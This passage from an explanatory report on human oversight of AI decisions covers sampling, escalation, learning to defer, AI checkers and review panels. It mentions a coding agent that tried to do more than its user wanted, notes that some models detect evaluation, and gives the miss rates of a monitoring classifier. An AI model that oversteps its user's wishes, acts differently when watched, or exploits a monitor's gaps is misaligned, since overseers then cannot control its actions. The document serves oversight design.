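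If an operator seeded errors at the airport's rate, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each case would see 100 seeded errors in about four shifts. One who spent five minutes on each would need about 36 shifts, or seven weeks. An operator can therefore assess a careful team quickly as a group, but assessing each member takes weeks.

Planted threats have two further weaknesses. The airport's system didn't show how often screeners raised false alarms about ordinary bags, so Buser and colleagues could not separate skill from a readiness to stop bags. They also warn that screeners who see threats only in software may assume a bag is safe when told it contains no planted item. They recommend keeping covert tests. An operator could run similar tests by having testers open shops in the invented world and trade like Tove.

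### When the sample decides who pays

In American food aid, checks on a sample of decisions have large consequences. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) supported 22.2 million households in the 2023 fiscal year, and state staff decided who qualified and for how much. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) reports that reviewers then checked 45,467 of those cases. The reviewers interview households again and have more time and information than the staff who made the original decisions. Federal officials recheck about a third of the cases. The paper estimates that the checks cost about $100 million a year, or roughly $2,200 a case.

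*Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, the government's page on the programme's payment accuracy, gives the national result a margin of 0.49 percentage points either way. The state results are less precise because federal officials checked so few cases in each state, from 155 in Delaware to 428 in Wisconsin. A typical state's 95% interval is about 4.4 points wide.

From October 2027, states will pay part of the benefits according to this measurement. States with an error rate of 6% or more will have to cover 5% of benefits, rising to 10% at an error rate of 8% and 15% at an error rate of 10%. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026) put the national rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62%. Bauer and Schanzenbach point out that a state measured at 8.5% would owe twice the share of a state measured at 7.1%, although the samples can't reliably show that their error rates differ. On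 the 2023 figures, California could have owed nothing or more than $2 billion, depending only on chance in the sampling.

An older set of penalties, still in force, allows for chance better. It applies only if the lower end of a state's interval exceeds 105% of the national rate for two years in a row. The hypothetical operator also needs to allow for chance, because halting the AI whenever the sample contained more than the expected 30 errors would stop it on nearly half of all ordinary days.

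Attaching money to a measure can also change what people do. The error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid, and reviewers ignore errors of $58 or less. Overpaying a household by $40 therefore adds nothing to the counted errors but increases the total they are divided by. *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) shows that modest overpayments lower a state's error rate more than correct payments do. It found no link between the strength of states' incentives and the fall in the number of households enrolled, so the incentive to overpay may not have changed states' behavior much yet.

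Wrongly refusing an eligible household doesn't raise the payment error rate. The federal Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) draws a separate sample of refusals and closed cases, and found errors in 44.52% of them in 2023. That figure includes procedural errors, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of those households were entitled to benefits. But states pay for errors in the sample used to calculate the payment error rate. Similarly, an operator that sampled only the AI's suspensions would never count the fraudsters the AI missed.

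States have also tampered with the measurement. Harden, who testified to the Senate's agriculture committee for the department's inspector general, said that nobody could have confidence in the reported error rate. States had hired consultants and set up committees to argue away errors in the sample instead of improving their decisions. A federal review found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies, and the department could not calculate a national rate for 2015, according to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. The rules now let such a committee discuss sampled errors only after the state has sent in its results, because FNS considers earlier discussion a source of bias.

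These staff were checking human decisions, but the incentive would be the same with an AI. If a bad sample can shut down the fraud rule, the managers who depend on the rule have a reason to dispute the 47th error, so the people who judge the sample should not report to those managers.

### Who acts on the result

An operator can also sample decisions honestly and then ignore the results. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece by Matthew Arthurs, describes an insurer whose AI raises output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size. The insurer cuts the share it reviews from 10% to 5% and still reports that people review the AI's work.

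The insurer in this example now gets a more precise error rate, because 5 per cent of 5,000 is 250 cases and it checked only 100 before. But each customer is half as likely to have a person look at their case. Arthurs makes a stronger point when he argues that the percentage matters less than what the company does with the findings. He wants insurers to set conditions that automatically increase scrutiny, such as a new version of the model, a rise in complaints or results outside agreed limits. US insurance regulators are moving in the same direction. He says that a model bulletin from their national association tells insurers to expect questions about the thresholds they use, and that 12 states were piloting a tool for examining insurers' AI systems in March 2026.

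Practitioners elsewhere report that such thresholds are often missing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Workshop participants asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction, and one said it was unclear what the plan is when someone detects an anomaly. Others had no reliable correct answers to compare an AI's output with. How often to monitor remains an open question.

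Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system works as intended, runs consistently, serves its users well, resists attack, obeys the law and has good effects on society. A sample of rulings mainly tests whether the system works as intended. If an attacker learned how to get rivals suspended and used the trick only a few times that day, reviewers could still find the usual 30 errors. The NIST publication collects experts' views and doesn't test any method, so it is better evidence of what practitioners lack than of what would work.

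It also notes that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them. An operator can guard against this by drawing the sample after the AI has decided, so the AI cannot treat the sampled cases differently.

### Before or after a decision takes effect

An operator can check a sample before the AI goes live, before a batch of its decisions takes effect, or afterwards.

| When reviewers check the sample | What a bad result can prevent | Main weakness |
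|---|---|---|
| In a pilot, before launch | Harm from every later decision | Later cases may differ from those in the pilot |
| While the whole batch waits | Harm from that batch | Right decisions wait too |
| After decisions take effect | Harm from future decisions | People already harmed need a reversal |

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a careful version of the pilot, which helps an organisation decide how strictly an automated verifier should screen the AI's answers. The organisation assigns each pilot task one of several levels of strictness at random, and experts judge the answers that pass. It then picks the level that releases the most answers while keeping the error rate among them below a chosen limit. An unlucky pilot could lead it to pick a level that breaks the limit, so it decides in advance how much of that risk to accept. The experts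 judge the kind of answers that people would receive, but the guarantee on the error rate holds only while new tasks resemble those in the pilot.

Holding a batch for review suits decisions that can wait. The operator of the invented world could hold the day's 50,000 suspensions overnight while reviewers checked 600 of them for ten minutes each, which would take about 13 people. If too many were wrong, none of the suspensions would take effect. The delay would give the real fraudsters an extra day of trading. Delay would defeat the purpose of deleting messages, so it makes more sense to sample those decisions afterwards. Sampling later also gives reviewers evidence that didn't exist earlier, such as a complaint or a bank's report of a stolen card.

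Sampling after launch can also adjust how much the AI decides alone. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that sends a decision to a person whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, and that moves the threshold as errors are found. People also check a small random share of the confident decisions, because otherwise nobody would see the errors among them and the software could not correct a threshold that was too low. If people check 0.3% of the confident decisions, the software counts each error they find there as about 333 errors.

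This lets the operator set a limit on the share of the AI's errors that escape review. The paper proves that the long-run share settles close to that limit even if the AI or its environment changes, assuming that the human auditor is always right. The method learns from errors, so the guarantee is weaker when there are few of them. The gap between the limit and the actual share is at most (1/*η* + 1/*γ*)/*n*, where *γ* is the spot-check rate, *η* is the threshold's step size and *n* is the number of errors the AI has made. With spot checks at 0.3% and 10,000 errors a day, the spot-check term, 1/(*γn*), is about half a percentage point after a week. If the AI improved until it made only 100 errors a day, that term would be about 48 points after a week, and the guarantee would be almost useless. The paper offers a variant with a different error measure for that situation.

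## Escalating some decisions and delegating the rest

Escalation means sending only selected decisions to a person. An operator can select them based on the stakes, the AI's confidence, disagreement between two systems, or complaints. For example, the software that Gibbs and colleagues propose sends people every decision that falls below a confidence threshold and checks a few of the AI's confident decisions at random.

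Suppose the operator of the invented online world sends reviewers 2% of the day's million rulings, and these 20,000 rulings contain 70% of the AI's errors. The reviewers still catch 60% of wrong rulings and overturn 5% of right ones, so they correct 4,200 of the 7,000 errors they see and overturn 650 of the 13,000 right rulings. Wrong outcomes fall from 10,000 to 6,450, whereas they rose to 53,500 when the same reviewers checked every ruling. At five minutes a case, the work takes about 210 people on eight-hour shifts.

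The reviewers do better because 35% of the rulings in this queue are wrong, compared with 1% of all rulings. If they catch 60% of the errors, they would do more good than harm even if they overturned 32% of the right rulings. If they overturn only 5% of the right rulings, they help as long as more than about 7.7% of their cases are wrong. This assumes that the operator's selection puts 70% of all errors in the queue, which a real operator would have to measure. If the 20,000 rulings contained fewer than about 1,540 errors, or 15% of all errors, the reviewers would do more harm than good.

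A longer queue can lead to more wrong outcomes. If the operator doubled the queue to 40,000 rulings and it then contained 80% of the errors, only 5% of the added rulings would be wrong. The reviewers would stop 600 more errors but overturn 950 more correct rulings. The operator would be paying about 420 people and end up with 6,800 wrong outcomes.

### Stakes and reversibility

An operator who selects by stakes decides in advance which kinds of ruling are serious enough for a person to review. Suspensions are the obvious candidate. On the earlier figures, reviewing all 50,000 a day would take about 520 people and reduce wrong outcomes only to 9,250. By number of errors alone, this is much worse than reviewing the doubtful 2%. But every error the reviewers stop would have cost somebody an income. A person would review Tove's case, and the method works even when the AI is highly confident in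 a wrong ruling.

Reversibility matters because people can wait to fix a mistake that is easy to undo. Anthropic uses it to decide which of its coding agent's actions to check. An action that can't change anything, such as reading a file, goes ahead without a check. So does an edit inside the user's project, because the user can review it later and undo it from the project's history. Only the remaining actions go to an automated check.

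A ruling that the operator can reverse in its records may still do permanent harm. Restoring Tove's account takes a second, but by then the festival is over. The operator could change the ruling instead of reviewing it, for example by letting accused traders keep selling while it holds their takings for three days. Fewer rulings would then need urgent human review, though honest traders would have to wait for their money.

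Sorting by category also misses cases that are serious for an unusual reason. Deleting a message rarely matters much, but if the AI deletes Tove's recall notice as spam, it removes the evidence that would have cleared Tove.

### The AI's own doubt

To escalate the decisions an AI is least sure of, the operator needs a measure of how sure it is. One method is to ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small language models, asking each question 20 times. On maths word problems, answers with more agreement were more often right. On medical questions, agreement was almost useless as a guide. When all 20 answers agreed, one model was right 79% of the time and the other 68%. If people had reviewed only the questions on which the answers differed, they would have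 missed all of the unanimous errors. Larger models may be better at estimating the accuracy of their own answers.

In the invented world, 3,000 errors never reach a reviewer because the AI made them with high confidence, so even perfect reviewers couldn't bring the total below 3,000. Tove's case is probably one of them. Forty refunds in an evening closely resemble fraud, and nothing in the payment records would lower the AI's confidence.

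Escalating the decisions an AI is unsure about has nevertheless worked with real people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had 1,501 participants each judge whether 30 factual statements were true. Participants could look things up, and they saw how likely GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, thought each statement was to be true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly what they would have scored by always following the AI. But when the AI put the odds at 50-50, participants were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than guessing. When the AI was confident, participants did worse than it did because they trusted their own view too much.

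The best design let the AI decide alone when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and sent the rest of the statements to people. The economists predicted that this design would be right 75.1% of the time, 1.8 percentage points more than the AI alone. A second experiment with new participants came within 1.6 points of that prediction. Showing people the AI's estimate on the statements they received added almost nothing to accuracy.

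Escalation adds less accuracy as the AI gets better. The economists estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best design would still send people some of the statements but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. The statements came from Wikipedia, which may well have been in the models' training data. A reviewer of Tove's case may know something that was in no model's training data, so the result might not carry over to her work.

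### Learning to defer

A threshold based on the AI's doubt doesn't account for how well the reviewer would judge the case. The AI may be unsure about a case that people find just as hard, or fairly sure about one that a person could judge easily. Learning to defer trains a system to hand over the cases that people judge better than it does. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. In 2018, Madras and colleagues began to model what happens after the classifier declines. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed a sound method for training such systems.

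One part of the system decides the case and another part decides whether to hand it over. Developers train both on past cases, each with the right answer and the answer a person gave. The quantity to minimise is the average of

(1 − *r*) × [AI wrong] + *r* × [person wrong]

where *r* is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The best possible rule hands a case over exactly when, for cases like it,

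P(person is right) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right)

Training can't minimise the number of errors directly, because a small adjustment to the system usually leaves that number unchanged and so doesn't show whether the adjustment helps. Mozannar and Sontag replaced the error count with a smooth function that has the same best solution.

Suppose the AI judges 90% of large bursts of refunds correctly, while reviewers who can see the shop's notices judge 97% correctly. A system trained this way would send Tove's case to the reviewers even though the AI is fairly sure. If the AI is right in 60% of disputes over the value of second-hand hats and reviewers are right in 55%, the AI should keep those disputes. But to learn that reviewers do better on bursts of refunds, the system needs reliable verdicts on past bursts, which the operator has only if someone investigated recalls properly.

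The standard method also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists correctly cleared 83% of mammograms without cancer early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. They built systems that learn how a person's accuracy changes over a session. The systems were about 1 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer on pictures of everyday objects, and 0.4 to 1.4 points more accurate on tweets that might contain hate speech.

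The researchers simulated most of the people in these tests. When they replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled pictures, the gains were similar, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. They have not tried the method with working clinicians or moderators. They also warn that an employer could use the record of a person's errors to monitor that person, and that a system that rarely sends cases to a tired reviewer won't detect when she has recovered.

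A system with several reviewers can also learn what each one is good at. In a simulation in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), three experts each knew four of ten kinds of picture, and the system learned to send pictures to the better-suited experts.

Handing a case over completely can waste information the AI has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a worked example in which the person and the machine each have access to a different feature of the case, and a predictor that combines both features is more accurate than either deciding alone. In Tove's case, the reviewer would only answer whether the shop announced a recall, and the AI would combine that answer with the payment records. Agarwal and colleagues looked for such a gain in fact-checking and found it negligible compared with their best design. The benefit presumably depends on how much information the person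 has that the AI lacks, and a reviewer who can read Tove's notice has the decisive fact.

### When the queue outgrows the staff

The number of reviewers usually stays the same even though the number of doubtful cases changes from day to day. If a festival brings unfamiliar kinds of trade to the invented world and the AI is unsure about 30,000 rulings a day instead of 20,000, the 210 reviewers fall behind by 10,000 cases a day. After a week they have 70,000 cases waiting, which is three and a half days' work even if nothing new arrives.

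Saketos and colleagues worked out the best rule for this situation. It compares the expected loss from letting the AI's answer stand with the loss from a review, including the delay that one more case causes for later ones. In their experiments, a wrong answer counted as a loss of 1, a review as 0.25 and each waiting case as 0.03 per round, and the expert finished a case in about a third of the rounds. By their formula, even with an empty queue, a case should go to the expert only if the AI's chance of being right is below about 69%. This threshold falls as the queue grows.

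In the invented world, this rule would let more doubtful rulings stand on festival days, when the AI is least reliable. That makes sense if waiting is harmful and the alternative is a hurried review. But the operator also has to decide whether suspended traders can trade while they wait. When reviewers are scarce, barring them would hurt the honest traders among them, while letting them trade would expose other people to fraud.

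The system in this model also learns how reliable the AI is, but only from the cases that people review. A system that relied on its average results so far could rate the AI as good at some kind of question too early, stop sending those questions to people, and never correct the mistake. To prevent this, the method assumes that the AI is unreliable until enough reviews have shown otherwise.

On the medical questions, a rule that took the AI's confidence at face value fell short of the best possible rule by 20 to 65 times as much as the most successful version of the proposed method did. The model assumes that the experts are always right, so these results concern how to use reviewers' time and don't show how well reviewers would do. A random sample of unescalated rulings would provide the same missing information.

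### Disagreement between systems

People can also find likely errors by having a second system judge the same cases and reviewing the ones where the two systems disagree. Suppose a second AI in the invented world also rules on all one million cases and gets 1% wrong, and each case has only two possible outcomes. The same reviewers look at every disagreement.

| Share of the first AI's errors that the second repeats | Cases sent to people | Errors among them | Wrong outcomes after review |
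|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 19,800 | 9,900 | 4,555 |
| 30% | 14,000 | 7,000 | 6,150 |
| 60% | 8,000 | 4,000 | 7,800 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 9,450 |

Half the decisions in each queue are wrong, so the reviewers always do more good than harm. But as the two systems make more of the same mistakes, fewer errors reach a person. An operator might see the shorter queue as good news, since the systems agree more often.

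In German breast screening, an AI can alert a radiologist when she judges scans clear that it finds highly suspicious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 463,094 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently, and each could choose to use AI software that also assessed them. Radiologists who used the software first read the scans without seeing any marks from the AI. If the AI then disagreed with a clear reading, the software showed an alert and pointed to the suspicious area.

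Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of these women, or about one alert in eleven, compared with one in 155 of all women screened with AI support. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and the radiologists did not call back more women for further tests. Staff of Vara, the company that makes the software, co-wrote the study, and the radiologists chose when to use it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But the study was large, and the women were ordinary patients.

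The software also tagged more than half of all scans as normal. Radiologists still read these, and in the group with AI support they found 20 cancers among 154,891 of them. If nobody had read them, those 20 women would have been told their scans were normal, although the researchers estimate that detection would still have been about 17% higher than without the AI. In the group where neither radiologist saw the tags, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had rated as normal, nearly twice the rate. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, since they read tagged scans in a median of 16 seconds and unclassified ones in 30. But there were few cancers in either group, and the two groups of scans may have differed in other ways.

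### Complaints

If the operator uses complaints to choose which decisions a human reviews, the people affected can point out errors that the AI made with high confidence. They can also point out failures to act, as when a cheated buyer reports a fraudster the AI took no action against. For some decisions, the GDPR gives people a right to ask for a human review.

The share of justified complaints in this queue depends on how many fraudsters also complain. Suppose 30% of the 5,000 wrongly suspended traders and 5% of the 45,000 real fraudsters complain. That makes 3,750 complaints, of which 40% are justified. Reviewing them takes 39 people, who lift 900 wrongful suspensions and let about 110 fraudsters back in. If the fraudsters learn that they lose nothing by complaining and 30% of them try it, the queue grows to 15,000 complaints, of which 10% are justified. Reviewing them then takes 156 people,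 who lift the same 900 wrongful suspensions but let 675 fraudsters back in.

The operator might respond by making complaints harder to file, with a fee or a longer form. This would also deter honest traders, perhaps more than professional fraudsters, who can treat the form as part of the job.

Even in the better case, 70% of the wrongly suspended traders never complain. Some don't know they can, and others depend on the operator for income and fear that a complaint will count against them. If residents who write in a minority language complain less than others, an operator who counts complaints may conclude that the AI treats them especially well.

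### Giving the first check to another AI

Delegated review gives the first check to another AI system, or to a specialised body that acts for the people affected. One example is Anthropic's classifier, which approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had tried to do more than its user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff.

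The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These cases also came to light because somebody had objected to the action. If the classifier tends to overlook the same actions as people do, its true miss rate is higher than 17%. In the company's study with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands and people missed 86%.

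The classifier works in two passes. A quick first pass missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second pass, which rechecks only what the first pass blocked, cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

In the invented world, it is worth missing some wrong rulings to avoid overturning many right ones. A checker with the error rates of the quick pass alone would stop 9,340 wrong rulings and overturn 84,150 right ones. With the rates of both passes together, it would stop 8,300 and overturn 3,960, so wrong outcomes would fall to 5,660, fewer than when the 210 human reviewers worked through their queue of doubtful rulings. Trade disputes differ a lot from coding, so a real checker's rates might be much worse. Its mistakes could also do more harm. When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way, but a wrong reversal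 in the invented world lets a fraudster back in.

The operator could have reviewers confirm each of the checker's 12,260 reversals. At the usual rates, reviewers catch 60% of wrong rulings and reject 5% of right ones, so they would restore 3,762 right rulings that the checker had overturned but also cancel 3,320 of its correct reversals. That would leave 5,218 wrong outcomes, about 440 fewer than with the checker alone, and would take 128 people. The reviewers might do more good reading cases that the checker can't judge.

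When Anthropic compared flagged sessions, it found that the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% under the classifier, which is consistent with its tests. It found a gap at every level of severity it tested. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and those users may work differently from others.

The classifier hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, the program stops. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, three wrong blocks in a row would be extremely rare if errors were independent, and 20 would take about 5,000 ordinary actions. One misunderstanding can cause several wrong blocks, but a user who gets a session back still has good reason to think something unusual is happening, unlike a user answering her fiftieth routine prompt.

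With this kind of escalation, a person learns about the state of the system as well as about a single action. In the invented world, the checker could alert the supervisor when it reverses an unusual number of suspensions under the fraud rule within an hour, so that she could look at the rule itself.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on the classifier, and it concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. The low catch rate among Anthropic's testers suggests that few users stay that careful for long, but someone who reviews one important change a week is much better placed to do it well.

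### Mistakes that the checker shares

A checker is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks, as the table of the two AIs shows. In March 2026 Anthropic's classifier was a Claude model, so it may have shared some of the agent's blind spots. Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. The study by Saketos and colleagues shows that a model can give the same wrong answer to a medical question 20 times.

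Giving a second AI different evidence may help more than using a different model. If a second AI in the invented world reads only payment records, it too will probably conclude that Tove committed fraud, whoever built it, but one that also reads shop notices might not. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's request and the action the agent is about to take, but withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk it into approving. In the company's tests, the classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions.

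People make the same kind of mistake about shared evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's information as independent of their own. If both conclusions rest on the same shadow in an image, their agreement adds very little evidence. Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train an AI to focus on information the person isn't already looking at. Such an AI might be less accurate alone but still make a better partner.

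### Who checks the checker

An operator who trusts an AI checker has to find out how often it is wrong. The errors it misses are among the rulings it approves, so counting the rulings it blocks isn't enough. In the example, 1,700 wrong rulings would remain among about 988,000 approvals, and a random sample of 3,000 approvals would contain about five of them. Because a better checker misses fewer errors, people have to read more cases to measure its error rate.

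An outside tester can do part of this work with prepared cases. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier on simulated attacks. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again on cases that Anthropic had never seen. Without such cases, a developer can improve its score by fixing only the examples it knows about. Over all the cases, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But the cases were artificial and deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

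Eventually a person has to judge some answers, and that person usually knows what the AI concluded. The 2025 paper *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, tests how this affects people's judgement. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In the first of two studies, 192 participants answered hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after discussing the question with a chatbot. The chatbot was right 75% of the time when asked directly. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right, and by trying to improve on its answers they made the results slightly worse.

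The participants had spent only about seven minutes on each question, so the second study gave 106 paid freelancers much more time. They answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Both groups were right about 74% of the time, so their research did no better than accepting every AI answer without checking it.

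The freelancers also became more confident in the AI's wrong answers as they researched. The team suspects that they took support for any claim in an answer as support for its conclusion, so confirming three correct statements in a wrong answer would make them more confident in it. Later participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, also became more confident in wrong answers.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answers. The group was tiny and not randomly assigned, but the result is a reason to let at least some checkers work from the evidence alone. AI judges might not avoid the problem, because other researchers have found confirmation bias in language models too.

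The AI in these studies was wrong about a quarter of the time, and the questions were outside most participants' experience. Reviewers who know the subject might do better. Still, the experiment shows that more time and a reward for being right are not always enough for reviewers to do well.

### Panels and representatives

Review can also be delegated to a group of people with time for each case and a mandate to act on what they find. Good evidence on such groups is scarce, and breast screening again offers some of the best. In Germany, if either radiologist finds a scan suspicious, the two discuss it with at least one head radiologist in a consensus conference. During the study by Eisemann and colleagues, these conferences considered 54,337 women and called back 19,330 for further tests. Without the conferences, if every suspicion had led to a callback, the number would have been nearly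 three times as high.

The conferences are therefore good at stopping false alarms. It's harder to know how many cancers they wrongly dismissed, because a woman who goes home gets no immediate test to reveal the mistake. The members also have similar training, and two of them have already given an opinion on the case. Norway's programme uses a similar procedure, which *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes as more accurate but time-consuming for radiologists.

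In the invented world, sending the whole escalated queue to panels would be too expensive, because three people spending ten minutes on each of the 20,000 doubtful rulings would require 1,250 staff. But a single panel could hear 48 cases a day. If its members represented traders and buyers, it could treat each case as evidence about a rule. After hearing Tove's case, it could require the operator to exempt refunds that follow a recall notice and to reopen similar cases, including those of traders who never complained.

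To do that, the panel would need access to records and the power to change the rule, which Ofqual's advisory group on exam grades lacked. Traders' representatives might also be too lenient with fellow traders, or keen to keep new rivals out, so buyers who have lost money to fraud should also have seats. The operator shouldn't choose all 48 cases, or the panel will see only the problems that the operator wants it to see. The panel should draw some cases itself, at random, from the rulings that nobody escalated.
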